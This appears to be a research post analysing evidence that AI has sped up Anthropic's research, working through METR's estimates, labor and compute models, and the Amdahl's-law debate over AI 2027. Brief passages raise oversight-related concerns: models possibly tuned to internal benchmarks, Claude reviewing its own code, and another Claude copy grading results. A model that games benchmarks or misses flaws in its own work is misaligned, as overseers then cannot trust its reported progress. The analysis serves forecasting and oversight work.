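To illustrate the third step, suppose a lab normally has to double its research effort every year to keep software progress steady, because ideas keep getting harder to find. AI then makes software progress 2.5 times as fast for four months. The lab makes ten months' worth of progress, which puts it six months ahead of its usual pace, so ideas are 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as hard to find as its normal growth allows for. To keep up the faster pace, it now needs 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5 times the normal research effort. With α at 0.5 and compute on its usual path, that takes 12.5 times the normal labor, up from 6.3 at the start. After two months, the figure would be 8.8.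 Cotra's 10x is therefore reasonable if AI has been the main cause for a few months, but the estimate depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which nobody knows well.

### Does the 12x from Anthropic's staff confirm it?

Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the figure of about 12x that staff at Anthropic report with internal models. The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and Brinsa says METR treated it as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had already pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

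The polls asked how much faster people were at their own work. As in earlier surveys, people may have answered about the tasks they now do with AI, many of which they wouldn't do without it. Cotra's 10x is instead a serial speedup across the whole job, so the two numbers could agree by chance.

The match also depends on the third step. Without it, a 12x labor speedup at α = 0.5 would make software progress 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.6 times as fast. That is above METR's central estimate but within the range that wouldn't surprise METR. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's result but are only weak evidence for it.

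### Where the 1.7x comes from

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, AI Futures (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that METR's findings imply a 1.7x acceleration due to AI alone. The simplest calculation that gives this number attributes 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI, which is 0.72, and adds it to 1. Splitting the increase on a logarithmic scale gives 1.9^0.8 = 1.67, which also rounds to 1.7. Without AI's help, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast as before the acceleration.

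By the table above, a 1.7x acceleration of overall progress takes a labor speedup of about 4x. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November.

Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before Mowshowitz's post, had already put the speedup at 1.5x or more.

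In another forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI's contribution was only 1.2x in May. If it then rose to 1.7x by November, the labor speedup must have risen from about 1.7x to 4.2x in six months (with α at 0.5). Either AI became much more useful very quickly, or METR credits it with too much of the acceleration.

Whether the 1.7x meets Anthropic's threshold depends on what the threshold requires. It is too low if AI has to account for the whole doubling, but METR's central estimates are enough if progress only has to double and AI only has to be the main reason.

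### Faster researchers and more chips

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stays on its usual path. On November 28, Tadepalli objected that Anthropic would have bought more compute to keep up with its faster researchers, and that counting the addition reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The argument uses Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and compute. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, each chip becomes more useful because researchers have more good experiments to run on it. If chips still cost the same and further progress is still worth as much, the lab should keep adding chips until it has four times as many. Software progress is then four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of that gain and compute 45%, matching their exponents in the rule. Splitting the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI in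 the same proportions gives AI 44% of the whole and experiment compute 36%, leaving 20% for everything else.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. That doesn't address Tadepalli's argument, which is about the compute used for experiments.

If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's researchers have sped up much less than Cotra thinks. To make software progress 2.5 times as fast, the lab needs only 2.5 times the labor if it also has 2.5 times the experiment compute it would normally have, but 5.3 times the labor if compute stays on its usual path. Kwa estimated the same 2.5x speedup from Anthropic's code output for the second quarter of 2026, though AI may well have become more helpful by October. The 12x from the Slack polls would be far too high in this case, because it would make overall progress more than eight times as fast.

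The weakest assumption is that chips cost the same no matter how many the lab wants. If it needs more quickly, it may have to pay more or take chips from training runs and paying customers, starting with the least valuable uses. The next table shows what happens when each additional chip costs more than the last, for a lab whose researchers have become four times as productive.

| Rise in the cost of an additional chip, per doubling of experiment compute | Experiment compute after the lab adjusts | AI's share of the gain from labor and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
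|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8x | 63% | 50% |
| 41% | 2.1x | 70% | 56% |
| 100% | 1.6x | 78% | 62% |
| No more chips at any price | 1x | 100% | 80% |

AI's share stays below half only if the cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. That is a strong assumption for a company competing with other labs for chips and whose customers want the same chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that Tadepalli accepts that the cost probably isn't constant. By that account, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold per doubling for AI's share of the combined gain to reach 80%. The model used for the table gives 2.4-fold.

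Even at that price, experiment compute would account for 16% of the total acceleration. So Tadepalli's general point still holds, but the claim that AI's share is below half is much less certain.

### Two meanings of "due to AI"

Part of this dispute is about terminology. Suppose AI makes a lab's researchers 2.5 times as productive, and the lab responds by buying 2.5 times its usual experiment compute. Software progress would then be 2.5 times as fast, and overall progress twice as fast.

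The lab could correctly report that AI made its progress 2 times or 1.44 times as fast, depending on the comparison. Without AI, the lab would progress at its old speed. It wouldn't have bought the extra chips, because its researchers couldn't have made good use of them. By this comparison, the whole doubling is due to AI. With AI but only the usual supply of chips, software progress would have been 1.66 times as fast and overall progress 1.44 times as fast.

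Someone forecasting the progress of a lab that can keep buying chips needs the first number. A government considering limits on experiment compute needs the second, and Tadepalli argues that the finding supports such limits. Anthropic's threshold seems to mix the two, because it depends on whether AI is the cause but excludes acceleration that comes from compute. The policy would be clearer if it specified how to count compute that the lab bought because of AI.

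If labor and compute are strong complements, the split also depends on which one you count first. If both rise fourfold and σ is 0.5, labor accounts for 38% of the gain when you count it first and 70% when you count it second. Under Greenblatt's rule, where σ is 1, the order makes no difference.

Some of the compute may have nothing to do with faster researchers. Todd estimated earlier in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, which would have paid for many more chips even if AI had never helped with research. The effect of those chips doesn't count as AI's contribution under either meaning. But the chip supply can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than its earlier trend, because the earlier pace of progress already reflected a growing supply.

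Better data could settle much of this. Anthropic has published a September snapshot of how it divides its compute. The same figures for each quarter since 2024 would show whether its experiment compute began to grow faster when its models began to improve faster. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped that check partway through.

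### Other reasons for faster scores

One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the lab's faster progress. By Greenblatt's rule, with a λ of 0.5 for parallel labor, doubling the research staff makes overall progress only 1.14 times as fast. To double the speed of progress by hiring alone, Anthropic would have needed about 28 times the staff it would otherwise have had. Hiring can't have accounted for most of the faster progress unless the new people were far better than their colleagues, since the rule is based only on the number of researchers.

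Another researcher says that coding an idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and that with AI they test many more ideas. This account fits the view that coding itself was the obstacle. It fits Tadepalli's view equally well, since all the extra experiments need chips.

The acceleration might also have been a single jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview's high score came from an unusually large training run, in which case Anthropic's pace could fall back once compute returned to trend. Mowshowitz says that, judging by the public models alone, progress could have jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. But the scores of newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. METR's data on training compute is also evidence against it.

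The earlier shift to reasoning models could explain part of the result. Epoch AI found that, after an initial jump, reasoning models had improved about two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it probably mixes slower progress from before the shift with faster progress from after it. Suppose the pace doubled halfway through the baseline and then stayed constant. The average pace over the baseline would be 1.5 times the original, so progress after October 2025 would look 1.33 times as fast as the baseline average. That is too little to explain 1.9x, but it could explain most of 1.4x.

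Finally, AECI may exaggerate how much better the models have become. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes its models for its internal benchmarks more than for the ones Epoch AI runs independently. METR itself warns that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, which are also the easiest tasks to train a model on.

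These doubts matter more for the labor estimate than for the pace. If the true overall multiplier is 1.4 and experiment compute rose along with labor, Anthropic's researchers need to be only 1.6 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the multiplier is 2 and compute stayed on its usual path, they need to be five or six times as productive, or around ten times if ideas have become much harder to find. The public evidence can't rule out either end of this range, though the lower half fits better with the estimates from code output.

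## Does AI also loosen the limits that hold research back?

Faster coding alone would probably not double a lab's pace. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI has probably also helped with the steps that usually limit the gains from faster coding. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI has helped somewhat with review, research judgment and the use of chips, though less than with writing code.

### Automated code review

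Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. People had missed these bugs, so the reviewer can catch some that human review doesn't.

Catching a third of serious bugs may not be enough when code output is growing so fast. Suppose each line of code is as likely as before to contain a serious bug, and the company merges eight times as many lines. If the reviewer catches a third of those bugs, the company has 5.3 times as many incidents as before. To keep incidents at the old level, the reviewer would have to catch seven out of eight.

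The result may also not apply to newer code. Anthropic's engineers probably wrote much of the code behind those incidents, whereas Claude now writes most of the code the company merges. A model reviewing its own code may miss the same problems it missed when writing it. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but not all agreed.

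Even modest help from AI can shorten the review queue a lot. In the earlier example, a team that could review 10 changes a day received 9.5, and each change spent an average of two days in review. If AI comments cut the time for each human review by a fifth, the team can review 12.5 changes a day, and the average falls to a third of a day. But if people respond by submitting 12 changes a day, the average returns to two days. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, which still described human review as a bottleneck when it reported these results.

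People can supervise more work when a simple measurement shows whether it succeeded. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The drop in errors was good evidence that the fixes worked, but few research decisions have such a clear test.

### Choosing the next step

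In Anthropic's test of research judgment, an AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time, but this figure depends on how the cases were chosen. Anthropic searched work sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, had taken a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point, while the judge could see how the session turned out. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the same comparisons.

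So the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. When the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If every decision fell into one of these two groups, Claude would win most comparisons only if more than two thirds of the decisions were detours. The 20% also suggests that the judge wasn't simply favoring AI. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, since both models faced the same cases.

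A researcher can benefit from a second opinion that is usually worse than their own. Suppose 20 of every 100 decisions are detours that each waste two days, and Claude has a better idea in 64% of those cases. A researcher who always recognizes the better idea avoids about 13 detours and saves about 26 days. A researcher who can't tell which idea is better and always follows Claude would avoid the same detours, but would also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

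Newer models still have trouble with this part of research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas and missed key results. This is compatible with Anthropic's test, in which a researcher had already chosen the problem and gathered the evidence. The models only had to suggest the next step, which is easier than deciding what to investigate.

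### Getting more from the same chips

AI could also loosen the limit on compute by reducing how much each experiment needs. In Anthropic's test of speeding up a small training program, Claude's average result rose from about 3x to about 52x in under a year. If real experiments had come to need only 1/52 as much compute, a lab would in effect have 52 times as much compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labor and compute, its software progress would then be 5.9 times as fast, well above what METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall pace implies.

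Real savings are probably far smaller, because engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code for large training runs. For example, if a run uses its chips at 40% of their peak speed, better use of the same chips can make it at most 2.5 times as fast. Further gains need a different algorithm or less precise arithmetic, either of which could make the model worse, so the lab has to use compute to check that it hasn't.

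Smaller savings would still be valuable. If AI made experiments 1.3 times as efficient, a lab that spends $10 billion a year on them would gain the equivalent of another $3 billion. By Greenblatt's rule, software progress would be about 12% faster.

The 52x figure is better evidence that AI saves labor, since a skilled person takes hours to reach even 4x.

### What people still decide

As of June 2026, people at Anthropic still chose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Claude could carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but Anthropic reported that large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged these results, and a person had chosen each problem.

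Faster work also gives people more to decide. Anthropic reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. If AI doubles the number of promising projects but doesn't help anyone choose among them, more projects will be left waiting for a decision.

People were still closely involved in the most important work in the fall. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. But researchers reported "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

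A lab might also keep requiring human approval for some decisions after AI has become good enough to make them. It may want a person to be responsible for starting an expensive training run, or for deciding that a model is safe to use. Better models won't remove the delays these approvals cause unless the lab changes its rules.

### A bet against Amdahl's law

People have argued since 2025 about whether such leftover work will keep AI from speeding up research enormously. The argument began with *AI 2027*, a scenario and forecast from AI Futures. In it, a "superhuman coder" makes progress 5 times as fast, a "superhuman AI researcher" 25 times and a "superintelligent AI researcher" 250 times. *AI 2027* estimated that people alone would need 19 years of research to get from the second milestone to the third. At 25 times the normal pace, that would take about nine months.

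Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that AI research includes many different activities, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing safety. Some will be harder to automate than others, and the slowest will limit the overall pace. By Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speedup is possible only if the activities that AI doesn't speed up make up less than 4% of the work, and a 250-fold speedup only if they make up less than 0.4%.

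*AI 2027* tried to answer this objection in advance. It argued that progress could more than double even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that up at all, because AI could choose much better experiments and the lab would learn more from each one. Newman replied that better choices can't make up for every slow activity, and that AI would probably be able to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well. Anthropic's 2026 evidence supports Newman on the order, since Claude is much better at running experiments than at setting goals.

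Greenblatt had a stronger reply, which Newman quotes in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Each milestone depends on AI's weakest relevant ability, so an AI that is worse than people at some important research activity is not yet a superhuman AI researcher. Greenblatt thinks such a researcher would have to be better than people at basically everything except vision. Once it exists, no work that only humans can do is left to slow it down, and the only remaining limits are things like compute and the time experiments take.

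The limit on research speed depends heavily on this definition, as an exchange in the comments on Newman's essay shows. Suppose research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. (If all 200 took equal time, the ten would make up 5% and the limit would be 20.) But if AI is as good as people at those ten activities and does them 30 times as fast, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. Newman answered that speed doesn't help when quality is too low. For example, many fast AIs may be worth very little if they choose bad experiments.

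Newman then withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but said that milestones defined so broadly might take longer to reach. That seems right, because Greenblatt's reply is correct about an AI that meets the definition of a superhuman AI researcher, but defining such an AI doesn't bring it about any sooner. Newman's original argument still applies to today's labs, where AI is worse than people at some activities, and to the superhuman coder, which only has to be better than people at engineering.

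The two sides also disagreed about how uneven AI's abilities would be along the way. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, expected coding to be automated only a little before less clearly defined skills. He argued that coding tasks that take months also involve vague goals and steps that are hard to check, so an AI that can do them should be able to do much else. Claude's large lead in well-specified work fits Newman's expectation better so far, but it doesn't test Lifland's argument about tasks that take months.

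Newman suggested watching whether AI helps with more kinds of research tasks and needs less supervision, or only gets faster at a fixed set. Anthropic's staff have corrected Claude less and less often over the past year, even on its most open-ended tasks. By Newman's test, this is evidence that the range of tasks is growing.

Lifland said the milestones cover everything researchers and engineers at the labs do, but mostly leave out data collection. If a lab needs medical experts to write and grade examples, it has to wait for them even if AI does all the other research.

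A very capable AI may also be less limited by compute. One commenter guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses compute ten times as well as a typical one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by twice that gap, on a logarithmic scale, would use compute 100 times as well as that employee. The commenter called this a naive extrapolation, and nobody knows whether it is possible to learn that much more from experiments.

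### How fast does the human-only share shrink?

Let h be the share of research work that only people can do. If AI does everything else instantly and research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 1/h.

The ceiling is higher if more of the automated work can partly make up for a shortage of human work. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the general formula:

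ceiling on research output = (1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, and it has to be below 1. At σ = 0, the formula gives 1/h.

| Work that only people can do (h) | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 4x |
| 25% | 4x | 16x |
| 10% | 10x | 100x |
| 5% | 20x | 400x |
| 1% | 100x | 10,000x |

These are limits on how much research work a lab gets done. The limit on the pace of progress is lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and need chips for experiments.

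If h halves every six months, the ceiling at σ = 0 quadruples in a year. But if h stays at 10%, making AI faster at everything else cannot raise the ceiling above 10. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and AI can do the rest, people could in principle direct 20 times as much research, provided they make decisions as well as before.

Jones finds that the share of human tasks AI can take over often matters more than how good it is at them. In the model's main example, σ is 0.5 and a third of the research budget initially goes to machines and other inputs besides people. To make progress ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least roughly half of the tasks people now do, however good it is at them. If AI takes over 60% of them, machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but if it takes over 80%, about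 10 times is enough.

The middle column of the next table shows the ceiling in Jones's model when all machines are infinitely productive. For AI research, this would mean unlimited compute for experiments. The last column applies the same formula to a case where the tasks AI has taken over cost nothing, but experiments cost as much as before.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if all machines are infinitely productive | Ceiling if experiments cost as much as before |
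|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 9x | 2.3x |
| 90% | 225x | 6.3x |
| 100% | no limit | 9x |

Jones's model therefore supports both sides of the dispute over *AI 2027*. Work that still needs humans can tightly limit progress even if AI is very good at everything else. But once AI can do all of that work, experiments set the limit, as Greenblatt argued. If experiments took half of the budget instead of a third, full automation would raise progress per dollar only fourfold. This result depends heavily on σ, and the data on labor and compute at AI companies can't show whether 0.5 is the right value.

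Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median σ of about 0.5. Those estimates come from differences among people on research teams, so they may not hold for AI and chips.

Neither table shows how quickly h is falling. To estimate this, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete in half of their attempts, where length means how long a skilled person would take. That length has doubled every four to seven months. If the share of research tasks above a given length halves each time the length quadruples, two doublings would halve the human-only share in 8 to 14 months.

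In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people only if two things grow fast enough: the ceiling set by the share of research that only humans can do, and the amount of AI research work each chip can do. Each must at least double whenever cumulative research effort doubles, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If the work per chip doesn't grow, automating more tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly.

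By Tadepalli's central estimates, the ceiling doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of research effort, while AI work per chip doubles only 1.07 times. At that rate of ceiling growth, and with Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, each doubling of research effort cuts the human-only share to about 40% of its previous level. In 80% of simulations, AI work per chip was the tighter limit. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of them.

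This is a reason to doubt that human-only work will be the main limit for long, but the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 0.60 to 8.22 doublings, so the ceiling might not rise fast enough. The task lengths also come from software and research tasks that AI completes only half the time, and a lab couldn't let AI decide to start a large training run at that success rate. The model leaves out compute for experiments, and it assumes the human-only share can keep shrinking forever. If a lab always kept 5% of the work for people, the ceiling would eventually stop rising.

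The human share also falls quickly in other forecasts. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as earlier ones.

### METR's outlook for the next year

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR also looked for limits that might stop research from accelerating further. By Mowshowitz's account, METR saw no such bottleneck and no strongly diminishing returns. Lorica reports that this outlook covers the next year.

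METR had good access to evidence on this question, including Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform and internal data on pretraining and reinforcement learning. A lab usually knows something about its chip deliveries and planned training runs a year ahead, so a one-year forecast is more credible than a five-year one.

But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which limits METR considered or how much faster it thought research could go before reaching them. Bot Mutiny notes that the public report also has no separate acceleration figures for each stage of training. Such figures could have shown whether some stages were already falling behind.

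METR's conclusion is compatible with the bottlenecks Anthropic describes. Slow code review can reduce the gain from faster coding without stopping research from accelerating. Some limits may also be hard to see in advance, because a step with spare capacity today can become the slowest one after the others speed up. Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, but it lists chip production, electricity grids and the speed of connections between chips as possible limits, none of which a lab can remove by automating its own research.
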